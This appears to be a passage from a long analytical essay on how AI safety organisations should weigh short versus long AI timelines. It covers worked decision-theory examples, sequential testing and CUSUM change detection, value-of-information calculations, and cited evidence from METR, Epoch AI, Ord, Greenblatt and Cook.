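Ord told 80,000 Hours that he was frustrated by claims that everybody should do only work that could show results within a year. It might still be right for someone in another profession to spend a year learning AI policy and then move into it, or for someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 to pursue that post. Someone who has already spent a year on such a path may have an unusually good chance of succeeding, which is a reason to continue.

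The programme's host, Rob Wiblin, replied that he had not heard anyone go as far as the one-year rule. Ord accepted that people who talk this way may only want to shift the field slightly. He also agreed with most of Greenblatt's points but thought each applied only to some people. Greenblatt had written about most of the available labour, weighted by quality, not about everybody, so the two men disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

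Money may be harder to use at short notice than skilled people. If timelines are short, Forethought expects a shortage of talent rather than funding, because there would be little time to start projects or train researchers.

We can represent a poor fit by lowering the value of the organisation's quick-payoff work in the short world from 10 to 5. Being late then loses only 3 a year, and the break-even belief rises from 1/3 to 4/7 (about 0.57). Two organisations that agree about timelines can therefore have good reason to do different work, before either considers what a change would cost.

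### Whether long-timeline work can wait

The claim that long-timeline work can wait is the weakest part of the argument. Training people and building a field both involve steps that have to happen in order. Students need teachers who were once students, and officials hold junior posts before senior ones. Delaney, who makes the option-value point, adds that community building takes years of steady effort that nobody can compress into the last few years.

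The loss from waiting can be large when growth compounds. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of AI safety's people and much of its money, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If a community growing at that rate stopped growing for three years and then resumed its earlier rate, it would from then on be 25–49% smaller than if it had never stopped. Forethought notes that communities can also lose momentum, drift in their values or lose their resources, but thinks the growth rate can account for these risks.

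In the example, suppose that slow-building work produces 6 units a year instead of 8 if it starts three years late. In the long world, an organisation that begins with quick-payoff work then produces 12 + 72 = 84 units instead of 120. Changing too early therefore loses 36 units, and the break-even belief rises from 1/3 to 36/(36 + 24) = 0.6. Reducing the value of postponed work by a quarter is enough to reverse the decision of an organisation at *p* = 0.5.

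There are some good reasons to think that switching to short-timeline work too early may do limited harm. Forethought expects that on longer timelines there may be an extended period when people can hire large numbers of AI systems as skilled as human researchers. That could make up for lost time in research, though it would probably help less with a treaty that depends on trust between governments. Ord points out that AI safety and governance probably have fewer people working on them now than they will later, so direct work now has extra value. Researchers also train others while doing urgent work, so a field doesn't stop growing when its members turn to short-timeline projects.

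These replies are strongest for work that depends mainly on money or research effort, and weakest for work that depends on a person's career, an institution's reputation or a series of negotiations. An organisation should therefore ask how much of its work it could restart in three years and what that would take.

### How well short-timeline work carries over

Some work aimed at short timelines clearly has lasting value, such as the skills researchers gain from it. Greenblatt expects this work to do little harm if AI takes longer, but he thinks the people doing it should still consider the harm it might do.

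Ord gives several reasons why work tailored to today's world may lose value. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote his essay, so the technology of 2035 may be just as unfamiliar. A crash might remove today's leading companies. He also thinks national or international projects become more likely to replace companies at the frontier as time passes. If they do, a strategy that relies on good relations with companies could become irrelevant. Forethought expects the AI safety community to have less influence over AI projects on longer timelines, especially if governments take control or development shifts to China.

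Some short-timeline measures might do harm in a long world. Ord gives the example of American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which may slow Chinese AI for a few years but by 2035 may have given China's chip industry the protection and incentive it needed to get ahead. If quick-payoff work in our example were worth −2 a year in the long world instead of 4, changing too early would lose 10 a year, and the break-even belief would be 10/18, or about 0.56.

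Whether short-timeline work stays useful if timelines turn out to be longer depends on the kind of work. Research methods and trained researchers probably keep more of their value than access to particular officials does, and a policy that provokes a response from another country may end up doing more harm than good.

### Whether the field already leans towards short timelines

Ord distinguishes hedging against early transformative AI from betting on it. Hedging means giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them, while betting means planning as if they were nearly certain and neglecting longer ones.

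In March 2026 he thought that professionals working on AI risk were already hedging strongly and might be starting to bet, though he wasn't sure because it is hard to know what everyone in the field is working on. One reply to his essay argued the opposite. It said that much research covered AI risks other than loss of control, but almost none examined how to solve those problems if timelines were short. Even if people in a field constantly discuss short timelines, much of their work can still be on projects that would take too long.

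The autumn's news has probably moved the field further towards short timelines. In November, thezvi supported the general direction of the change but worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline scenario rather than a possibility.

### Ord's book

Ord allows about five years for a book. Planning it, finding a publisher and writing it take about three and a half years, typesetting and printing take roughly another year, and readers then need a year or so to act on it.

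Toby Ord doubted whether to write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close. There turned out to be time, and many people working on large-scale risks have told him that the book inspired them. He later thought it was too late to write another, but he now thinks he gave this argument too much weight, since on his timelines a new book would still keep 80% of its value.

If the chance that AI arrives before a slow project finishes is *h*, the project keeps 1 − *h* of its expected value, so it must be at least 1/(1 − *h*) times as good as the quick alternative to be worth doing.

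| Chance that AI arrives first | Share of value kept | How many times better the slow project must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

The top row shows Ord's own estimate. The middle row is close to the view of Greenblatt, who gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, although that milestone may come before transformative AI as Ord defines it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) summarises the interview with the same two figures, a loss of 20% or even 50%, and says that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact easily makes up for either.

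The result therefore depends mostly on how often slow projects are that much better. Ord thinks a factor of ten is not uncommon, and cites Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance as examples. But these projects succeeded, and many books and new organisations achieve little. Someone choosing a project today has to average over the failures too, so the expected factor is likely to be lower than his examples suggest.

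The calculation also leaves out leverage. Suppose, for illustration, that quick work is worth three times as much if transformative AI arrives within five years. On Ord's probabilities, its expected value rises from 1 to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 = 1.4. The book still keeps only 80% of its value, so to match the quick work it must now be 1.4/0.8 = 1.75 times as good before that discount, instead of 1.25 times. Ord conceded to 80,000 Hours that he may have focused too much on the chance of being overtaken and too little on such considerations.

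Even so, he thinks timelines should change many plans. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. In the other half of cases, he thinks they should choose something faster.

### Expected value and regret

So far we have weighted each error by its probability. We could also look at how much the organisation might regret its choice. In decision theory, regret is the difference between what a choice produced and what the best choice for that world would have produced.

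| Regret for each year of work (invented) | Short world | Long world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick-payoff work | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow-building work | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the organisation must choose one of these two lines of work, the rule favours quick-payoff work, whose largest regret is 4, against 8 for slow-building work. The rule does not use *p*, so it favours quick-payoff work even if the short world is extremely unlikely. Slow-building work has the higher expected value whenever *p* is below 1/3. At *p* = 0.05, for example, its expected value is 7.7 a year, against 4.3 for quick-payoff work.

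Expected regret, the sum of each regret multiplied by its probability, is 4(1 − *p*) for quick-payoff work and 8*p* for slow-building work. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3. Minimising expected regret always gives the same answer as maximising expected value, because the best result in each world is the same whatever the organisation chose. The minimax rule differs because it ignores the probabilities, not because it uses regret.

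In the August interview, Ord criticised people who let anticipated regret guide their plans. If transformative AI arrived while his publisher was still typesetting his book, he would wish he had never started it. But he thinks a small chance of feeling like a "chump" is no reason to turn down a project with a higher expected value, and said no textbook on rationality recommends choosing that way. Wiblin's list of 14 mistakes that Ord sees people make about timelines includes choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than one that maximises impact.

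Ord is describing something less systematic than minimax regret, a rule that decision theorists do study, mainly for choices where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. His remark about textbooks would be a little too strong if applied to that rule. An author whose book comes out too late has a vivid reason for regret, whereas someone who never started a useful field may not notice what they lost. People who go by the regret they can most easily imagine will therefore tend to undervalue slow projects. Fear of embarrassment can also have the opposite effect, if an organisation avoids preparing for 2027 because it doesn't want to look foolish in 2028.

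An organisation that doesn't know *p* well enough to calculate an expected value may still be able to choose using a rough range. Suppose it can say only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The advantage of quick-payoff work is 12*p* − 4 a year, so in the worst case the organisation loses 2.8 a year by choosing quick-payoff work and 0.8 by choosing slow-building work. Slow-building work is the more cautious choice. If the range were 0.2 to 0.5, the largest losses would be 1.6 for quick-payoff work and 2 for slow-building work, so quick-payoff work would be more cautious. With two options like these, this method always gives the same answer as comparing the middle of the range with 1/3.

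## Telling a real change of pace from noise

An organisation that knows its break-even belief still has to decide how many readings of AI progress to collect before acting. Each extra reading makes a mistake less likely but delays the decision. The best rule for when to stop collecting depends on whether the organisation wants to learn which of two fixed worlds it has been in all along or to detect a change in the pace of progress.

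### Two fixed worlds

The standard rule for choosing between two fixed possibilities is the sequential probability ratio test, from Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The user picks tolerable error rates, which set an upper and a lower threshold, and then multiplies together the likelihood ratios from successive readings until the product reaches one of the thresholds. If both error rates may be at most 10%, the user decides for the short world when the product reaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 and for the long world when it falls to 1/9.

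In our invented example, each fast reading doubles the product and each slow one halves it, so only the difference between the number of fast and slow readings matters. Three more fast readings than slow ones give a product of 8, which is not quite enough, and four more give 16, which is enough. The organisation therefore has to wait until one kind outnumbers the other by four.

This gives the wrong answer about 6% of the time. Any sequence that ends with fast readings four ahead is 16 times as probable in the short world as in the long one. If *e* is the chance of a wrong answer in either world, a sequence ends this way with probability 1 − *e* in the short world and *e* in the long one. So 1 − *e* = 16*e*, and *e* = 1/17.

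The average wait can be calculated with Wald's identity, under which the expected final sum equals the expected number of steps times the average step. In the short world, the lead of fast readings grows by an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 a quarter. The test stops at a lead of +4 with probability 16/17 and −4 with probability 1/17, so the average final lead is 3.53. Dividing this by 1/3 gives an average wait of 10.6 quarters.

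In the short world, transformative AI arrives after only 12 quarters, and in about one case in four the test would still be running by then. With a 5% limit on each error, as is customary in many sciences, the organisation would need a lead of five. That takes 14 quarters on average, which is longer than the short world lasts.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that Wald's test needs the fewest readings on average of all tests with the same error rates, so a cleverer analysis of the same readings would not help much. Fixing the number of readings in advance and going with the majority would take fifteen readings to bring the error rate below 10%.

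More informative readings would shorten the wait considerably. If a reading were fast with probability 0.8 in the short world and 0.2 in the long one, a lead of two readings would give the same 6% error rate, and the wait would average just under three quarters.

The organisation can also accept more errors. The last column of the table gives the expected loss, in the example's units, for an organisation that starts at *p* = 0.25, does slow-building work until the test ends, and then follows the result. If it moves to quick-payoff work by mistake, it moves back after three years without transformative AI. The calculation leaves out switching costs.

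| Lead required | Chance of a wrong answer | Average wait (quarters) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 11% | 7 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 6% | 10.6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3% | 14.1 | 5.0 |

An organisation that never changed strategy would lose 6. The best rule here is to change at a lead of two, which is wrong one time in five. An organisation that insisted on the 5% standard would lose about a quarter more, because if timelines were short it would spend most of its time on the wrong work.

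This result depends on how much harm each error does. If moving too early did three times as much harm, a lead of four would be best. Wald left this judgement to the user, writing in a companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), that investigators are free to decide which risks of a wrong decision they can accept. Scientific journals set strict standards partly because a false result can mislead other researchers for years, while a late result usually does little harm. If timelines are in fact short, an AI safety organisation is in the opposite situation, where being late does more harm.

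A rule's error rate also differs from how confident an organisation should be after applying it. A lead of two gives the right answer 80% of the time in either world, but two net fast readings raise an organisation's probability of being in the fast world from *p* = 0.25 to only 57%, as we calculated earlier.

### A pace that changes

Wald's test assumes that the world has been the same throughout, and it can do serious harm if that is false. Suppose an organisation at *p* = 0.25 sees eight slow readings in a row, and then AI progress speeds up for good. The slow readings have cut its odds on the short world from 1:3 to 1:768. Fast readings now outnumber slow ones by only one more every three quarters, so it would take 24 quarters on average just to return to 0.25. The delay comes from using readings that were good evidence about the old pace to judge the new one.

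In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". The user keeps a running total of the evidence that the pace has changed, never lets it fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a set limit. In general each reading contributes the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, but in our example every reading is equally strong evidence, so we can add 1 for a fast reading and subtract 1 for a slow one.

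The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* explains CUSUM as Wald's sequential test run repeatedly, with the sum reset to zero each time the evidence favours "no change". Eight slow readings therefore leave the sum at zero. If each fast reading adds one, two in a row then bring it to a limit of two.

The step probabilities determine how often this rule raises a false alarm. Before any change, a reading is fast with probability 1/3.

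- With the sum at zero, the organisation waits 3 quarters on average for a fast reading to lift it to one.
- From one, the next reading either takes the sum to two or sends it back to zero, from where it has to climb again. If *a* is the average time from one to two, then *a* = 1 + (2/3)(3 + *a*), so *a* = 9.
- A false alarm therefore comes after 3 + 9 = 12 quarters on average.

After a change, a reading is fast with probability 2/3. On average, the same two steps then take 1.5 and 2.25 quarters, so the alarm comes 3.75 quarters after the change if the sum was at zero when the pace changed. A higher limit adds more steps of the same kind.

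| Limit | Average time to a false alarm (quarters) | Average delay after a real change (quarters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 33 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 78 | 9.2 |

No rule that raises false alarms as rarely as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case average delay. The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes Gary Lorden's use of this measure to compare rules. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) defines it as the longest average delay a rule can have, whatever the readings were before the change. For CUSUM, the worst case is a sum of zero when the change happens. Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly the best.

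Albert Shiryaev's version suits an organisation that already has a view about when a change might come. He assumed that if the pace hasn't yet changed, it has a fixed chance of changing in each period. Before updating on each reading, the user increases their probability that a change has happened to account for this chance. They raise the alarm when the updated probability passes a threshold.

Suppose that chance is 5% a quarter (an invented figure) and the organisation starts sure that nothing has changed. Three fast readings in a row raise its belief in a change to 10%, 25% and then 44%. A long run of slow readings leaves the belief at about 5%, so Shiryaev's rule protects against being weighed down by old evidence much as CUSUM does. If the assumptions are right, his rule gives the shortest average delay for a chosen probability of a false alarm.

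### Choosing the limit

Raising the CUSUM limit by one more than doubles the time between false alarms, but adds nearly three quarters to the delay. This trade-off depends on how much information an average reading gives, so small changes are hard to detect. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of its standard deviation, which is too little to see in a graph. Shiryaev's rule took about 500 readings to detect the change. An organisation with four readings a year could not detect such a change in time.

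Suppose AI progress stays slow for six years and then speeds up, which puts the organisation in the short world. With a limit of two, it would expect about two false alarms in those six years. With a limit of three, it would expect fewer than one, but would notice the change 2.6 quarters later than at a limit of two. Each quarter of slow-building work in the short world loses 2 units, so the extra delay loses about 5 units.

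The higher limit avoids about 1.3 false alarms, so it is worth using if each false alarm loses the organisation more than about 4 units. Doing quick-payoff work by mistake loses 1 unit a quarter, so the organisation should choose the higher limit if it would take more than about a year to recognise the mistake. Any losses from switching itself would strengthen the case for the higher limit.

### Tests on real measures

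In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted four measures of AI ability with eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted later data held out from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: Epoch AI's general index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematical ability.

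Epoch AI found that two straight lines usually fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models began higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. Curves that fit past data equally well can imply dates years apart, which matters for an organisation's plans.

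The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed one.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines public records of discoveries, rather than benchmarks, for signs of faster progress. Discovery of software vulnerabilities had clearly sped up. Developers of the data-transfer tool cURL recorded 9 in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August.

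Seven series on the efficiency of algorithms showed no clear change of pace. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving at its usual rate. METR called several other series too sparse to judge, including David Hilbert's 1900 list of mathematical problems. It also warned that AI agents had collected and analysed the data, so mistakes probably remained.

The difference between the series for vulnerabilities and algorithms may reflect what AI can do. METR suggests that people may instead have spent far more on looking for vulnerabilities, and that AI companies may be keeping their improvements to algorithms secret. An organisation watching only one series could conclude that the pace had changed or that it hadn't, depending on which one it watched.

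The more series an organisation watches, the more false alarms it will get. With ten independent series and a CUSUM limit of two, it would get nearly one every quarter. It should choose in advance the few measures that would change its plans, or require several measures to agree before it changes them.

### Where the models fit badly

The calculations assume that readings are independent, but real readings often aren't. If each reading in the example appeared twice in a row, a lead of four would be equivalent to a lead of two, and would be wrong 20% of the time instead of 6%. With a CUSUM limit of two, false alarms would come every 6 quarters instead of every 12.

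Three of the unreleased models in METR's recent evidence on Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Because they came from the same company within about four months, they provide much less evidence than three independent readings would.

Those models still helped to answer a separate question, whether progress had sped up or had only jumped once. thezvi thinks that someone looking only at public models could have argued for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate afterwards, but that the internal models rule this out. In our example, a single jump would produce one fast reading and a lasting change would produce several in a row, which is a good reason to set the limit above one.

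Even a large jump is only one observation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated a growth rate of about 16 times a year from the productivity gains Anthropic's staff reported for just two successive models, though he doubted the size of those gains.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of fast and slow readings either. Suppose the organisation believes a fast reading has probability 2/3 after a change and 1/3 before one, but the true values are 0.6 and 0.4. With a limit of two, false alarms come every 8.75 quarters on average instead of every 12, and the average delay in detecting a change grows from 3.75 quarters to 4.4. The organisation could not tell this from its own records, because it would see only a few alarms in a decade.

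Experts with far better access also find it hard to tell a real change of pace from noise. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Infobae reports that METR changed its understanding of possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

A test also becomes a poor measure of progress once AI models answer nearly every question correctly, because the next model can't score much higher, however much better it is. Measured progress then slows even if real progress doesn't, and a CUSUM would stay near zero through a real acceleration. Epoch AI considers the main limit on its analysis to be the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide range of models.

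Replacing an outdated test can make the pace of progress appear to change when it hasn't. When METR (2026) introduced a new version of its time-horizon tasks in January, most of its estimates for individual models stayed within their earlier margins of error, but the growth trend changed slightly. An organisation that uses such a series should recalculate its old readings on the new version before adding new ones to the sum.

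An alarm can be a reason to investigate before deciding whether to change strategy. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) proposes collecting data as fast as possible after a CUSUM alarm, until the alarm passes or the evidence justifies stopping the process. An AI safety organisation could set a low limit for gathering more evidence and a higher one for changing its work. Once it reached the lower limit, it could interview researchers at AI companies or pay for new tests of existing models. It can't make the companies release new models any sooner, so it would still have to wait for some of the evidence.

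## What more evidence is worth, and when to wait for it

An organisation that waits for more evidence gives up whatever it would have gained by acting in the meantime. Waiting makes sense only if the evidence might change what the organisation does, and if it can still act usefully once the evidence arrives.

### The value of information

We can write the value of information as a formula. If *s* stands for a signal that might appear, then

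value of information = Σ P(*s*) × (value of the best choice after *s*) − (value of the best choice now),

where Σ means adding up over all the possible signals.

Suppose our invented organisation puts *p* at 0.25 and can change strategy without loss. Its best choice now is slow-building work, worth 6.5 a year, but it is about to see one quarterly reading of AI progress. A fast reading, which has a probability of 5/12, would raise *p* to 0.40, where quick-payoff work is worth 6.4 a year and slow-building work 5.6. A slow reading would lower *p* to 0.14, where slow-building work is worth 7.14. Choosing after the reading is therefore worth 5/12 × 6.4 + 7/12 × 7.14 = 6.83 a year, which is 0.33 more than choosing now.

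All of that gain comes from the fast reading. After a slow one, the organisation does what it would have done anyway.

At *p* = 0.1, even a fast reading would raise *p* only to 0.18, still below the break-even belief of 1/3. The organisation would continue its slow-building work whatever the result, so the reading has no value. At *p* = 0.6, a slow reading would lower *p* only to 0.43, and quick-payoff work would remain the better choice. A reading doubles or halves the odds, and the break-even odds are 1 to 2, so a single reading has value only if *p* is between 0.2 and 0.5.

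No evidence can be worth more to the organisation than learning for certain which world it is in. At *p* = 0.25, it would gain 8 a year from knowing this in the short world and nothing in the long one, or 2 a year on average. The average gain is highest at the break-even belief, where it is 2.67. At *p* = 0.9 it is only 0.4, because the organisation is already doing quick-payoff work and is probably right to.

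Evidence can surprise people without being worth much to them. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below what METR found at Anthropic. But Greenblatt already thought that most people should focus on short timelines, so the surprise probably gave him little reason to change his advice.

An organisation can apply the definition without any numbers. Before paying for a forecast, its staff can write down what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing whatever the result, the forecast isn't worth buying for this decision.

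### Waiting in a two-year example

Now suppose the organisation does slow-building work, holds *p* = 0.5 and is considering a pivot, meaning a change in its main line of work. The pivot costs 4, and the organisation counts only the next two years. At *p* = 0.5, quick-payoff work is worth 2 a year more than slow-building work, so pivoting now gains 4 over the two years, for a net value of 0.

Alternatively, the organisation could wait a year for a strong signal that will either raise *p* to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, with equal probability. At 0.8, quick-payoff work would be worth 5.6 more over the remaining year, or 1.6 after the switching cost. At 0.2, the organisation would keep its current strategy and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, more than pivoting now.

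We can find how high *p* must be for an immediate pivot to be the better choice. A pivot now is worth 2(12*p* − 4) − 4 = 24*p* − 12, which is positive above *p* = 0.50. The favourable signal appears with probability 0.8 in the short world, where a pivot after one year gains 8 − 4 = 4. It appears with probability 0.2 in the long world, where the pivot loses 4 + 4 = 8. Waiting is therefore worth

0.8*p* × 4 − 0.2(1 − *p*) × 8 = 4.8*p* − 1.6.

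Waiting and pivoting immediately have the same expected value at *p* = 0.54. An organisation with a belief between 0.50 and 0.54 should wait, even though pivoting immediately would have a positive expected value.

The increase is small because a year's wait uses up half the time in which the pivot could make up for the losses it causes. Weaker evidence can be worth more if it arrives sooner. The table compares the signal with the example's ordinary quarterly readings, which only double or halve the odds.

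| What the organisation does at *p* = 0.5 | Value over two years |
|---|---|
| Pivots now | 0 |
| Waits a year for one ordinary reading | 0 |
| Waits a year for four ordinary readings | 0.7 |
| Waits a year for the strong signal | 0.8 |
| Waits three months for one ordinary reading | 1.5 |

A fast reading after three months would raise *p* to 2/3. Quick-payoff work would then be worth 4 more per year for the remaining 21 months, a gain of 7, or 3 after the switching cost. A fast reading comes half the time, so the expected gain is 1.5. When a reading is due in three months, the *p* needed to justify pivoting at once rises to 0.61.

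### Why only the bad news matters

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about the environment. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible and people might later learn that the area was more valuable untouched. They showed that the chance to learn is a benefit of leaving the area alone, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, and called this benefit quasi-option value. In the same year Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

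Michael Hanemann later showed that quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has kept the option open. At *p* = 0.5 in our example it is 0.8, because waiting is worth 0.8 with the signal and 0 without it. Without the signal, *p* would still be 0.5 with one year left, and the organisation wouldn't pivot.

In a 1983 paper on why firms postpone investment, Ben Bernanke described what he called the bad news principle. A firm deciding whether to invest now or wait should consider how likely bad news is and how bad it could be, but can ignore how good the good news might be.

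We can see why in the example. After a favourable signal, the organisation does quick-payoff work in the second year and incurs the switching cost once, whether it pivoted at the start or waited. Waiting therefore changes the outcome only by losing 2 in the first year and, if the signal is unfavourable, by saving the switching cost of 4 and avoiding a second-year loss of 1.6. An unfavourable signal has a probability of one half, so waiting gains 0.5 × 5.6 − 2 = 0.8. Waiting would still be worth 0.8 if a favourable signal could raise *p* to either 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability.

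An organisation considering a pivot to quick-payoff work should wait only if it has a fair chance of soon seeing evidence that transformative AI is far away. More signs of fast progress would only confirm the pivot, so it has no reason to wait for them. For an organisation considering a move towards slow-building work, the evidence that could change its decision is evidence of short timelines.

An obstacle to faster AI research could appear in algorithms, compute or data within a year, and would be a reason to move timelines later. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in these areas over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident in that conclusion.

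The other is slow growth in what AI can do in real work. Naam estimates that AI completes 80% of real research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give times 33 and 41 times as long. The growth rate matters more than the size of this gap, because even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years of progress if the doubling time is four months. OpenAI released monthly figures in September and extended them in November, so an organisation could learn from a few more months of figures whether AI's performance in real work is catching up with the benchmark extrapolations.

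### When time may run out

So far we have assumed that the organisation is certain to have two years. Suppose instead that in the short world there is a 0.5 probability that transformative AI arrives after the first year, and that neither kind of work has any value once it does.

Pivoting now still gains 2 in the first year. In the second year, the organisation has a 25% chance of being in the short world with AI not yet arrived, which contributes 0.25 × 8 = 2, and a 50% chance of being in the long world, which contributes 0.5 × (−4) = −2. The second year therefore adds nothing, and the pivot is worth 2 − 4 = −2.

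Waiting is now worth 0 instead of 0.8. If the first year passes without transformative AI, *p* falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because half of the short-timeline worlds would have had it by then. A favourable signal then raises *p* only to 2/3, where the gain from one year of quick-payoff work exactly equals the loss from pivoting.

In this example, a near deadline makes waiting less valuable, but it reduces the value of an immediate pivot even more, because the pivot has less time to make up for its cost. The belief needed to justify pivoting at once therefore rises from 0.54 to 0.62. If switching cost 1 instead of 4, changing at once would be better, worth 1.75 against 0.9 for waiting, counting the chance to change back after a bad signal. When AI may arrive soon, an organisation should quickly make the changes that cost little and be more careful about those that cost a lot.

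The economist Robert Pindyck (2000) described two irreversibilities that affect when to adopt environmental policy. A policy to cut emissions makes firms pay for equipment, and they can't get that money back if climate change turns out to be mild, so there is a reason to wait. But there is also a reason to act early, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time and later policy can't easily undo the damage from emissions in the meantime.

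If an AI safety organisation closes a training programme, the teachers will find other jobs and the programme may never reopen, which favours waiting. The organisation may also have a chance that won't come again, such as advising officials who are drafting rules this year, which favours acting now. If the chance to pivot were certain to vanish after a year, waiting would be worth nothing, and the belief needed to pivot at once would fall from 0.54 back to 0.50. If the chance were as likely to vanish as not, the belief needed would be 0.52.

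An organisation can sometimes spend resources now so that it can still act later. Winter and Bullock recommend this to governments in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that governments will probably be too late if they start building the capacity to regulate AI only once its risks are unmistakable, because institutions take a long time to build. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while hiring experts, gathering information from AI companies and preparing rules that they can update quickly.

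Their argument depends on preparation requiring little money or effort. They say their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies, but some companies would probably dispute this, since the measures include reporting requirements and possibly mandatory testing by governments. They also claim that if transformative AI may be near, almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly is worthwhile. This may be reasonable for a large government, but an AI safety organisation with twenty staff has to take preparation time from other work.

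Suppose that, in the two-year example without early arrival, such an organisation could reduce its later switching cost from 4 to 2 by preparing now. The value of waiting would rise from 0.8 to 0.5 × (5.6 − 2) = 1.8, so the preparation would be worth up to 1 to the organisation. To prepare, it might ask one researcher to keep in touch with AI companies, or agree with a funder in advance that it may move a grant to other work.

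### What better timelines are worth to a funder

In his 2022 extension of the spending model, Cook considered a funder unsure which of two sets of timelines is right. The short timelines had a median of 2027, and the medium ones, taken from Metaculus forecasters, had a median of 2039. Cook calculated the best spending schedule for each belief the funder might hold. He then compared two funders who hold the same new belief, one who keeps the old schedule and one who adopts the best schedule for the new belief. He measured results by the probability that AGI goes well, with a discount for delay.

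The table gives Cook's results for a problem of medium difficulty. In the second model, people decide when to stop building up their skills and numbers and put everything into urgent work. He thinks this model is more applicable to individuals and teams.

| Change of belief | Result with the old schedule | Result with the new schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money: certain of medium, then short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
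| Spending money: certain of short, then medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Using capacity: certain of medium, then short | 0.113 | 0.134 | about 18% |
| Using capacity: certain of short, then medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | about 45% |

In both models, a funder who is wrongly certain of short timelines gains more from learning the truth than one who is wrongly certain of medium timelines. Cook's summary gives the opposite order, with 40% for a move from medium to short timelines and 20% for the reverse. The summary has probably swapped the two figures, since the utilities he prints are consistent with his analysis of them.

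We can calculate a break-even belief from the same utilities, as we did for the example. If the funder had to choose one of the two pure spending schedules, changing too early would lose 0.172 − 0.127 = 0.045 in utility, and changing too late would lose 0.213 − 0.178 = 0.035. The funder should therefore follow the short-timeline schedule only if their probability of short timelines is above 0.045/(0.045 + 0.035) = 0.56. In the capacity model, the break-even belief is 0.77. Both are well above the 1/3 in our example, mainly because money and skills keep growing if people don't use them early, and someone who has spent them by 2030 has little left for 2039.

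Cook also found that changing a belief by less than 10 percentage points brings almost no gain, and even a move from 40% to 60% brings very little. A funder can adjust spending by small amounts, and small errors near the best schedule do little harm. If the loss grew with the square of the error, and a 100-point error caused a 20–35% loss, a 10-point error would cause a loss of only 0.2–0.35%.

This result doesn't carry over to an organisation that has to choose between two lines of work. Suppose the organisation in our example ought to believe *p* = 0.43 but believes 0.33, and so stays just on the wrong side of break-even. This 10-point error loses it 1.2 of a possible 6.6 units a year, or 18%. At *p* = 0.8, an error of the same size would lose it nothing. A funder can ignore most small changes in timelines, but an organisation has to know whether it is close to its break-even belief.

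Cook thinks studying timelines is most useful to people whose beliefs would easily change, and to people who are already very confident that timelines are short, especially if they are giving up long-term growth for urgent work. The largest gains he calculates are about as big as the gain from moving the whole community from its spending rate at the time to the best rate.

In an appendix that he calls "highly flawed", he asks how long it is worth stopping work to think about timelines. We can estimate this more simply. If an organisation has *N* years left and thinking for *T* years would raise its later output by 20%, it breaks even when 1.2(*N* − *T*) = *N*, so *T* = *N*/6, which is six months if it has three years and two and a half years if it has fifteen. But to gain 20%, the organisation must be almost certain of the wrong timelines and then discover its mistake. If the chance of that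 is only 1 in 10, the expected gain is about 2%, and the organisation should spend at most three weeks out of three years or fifteen weeks out of fifteen years.

### What has changed since 2022

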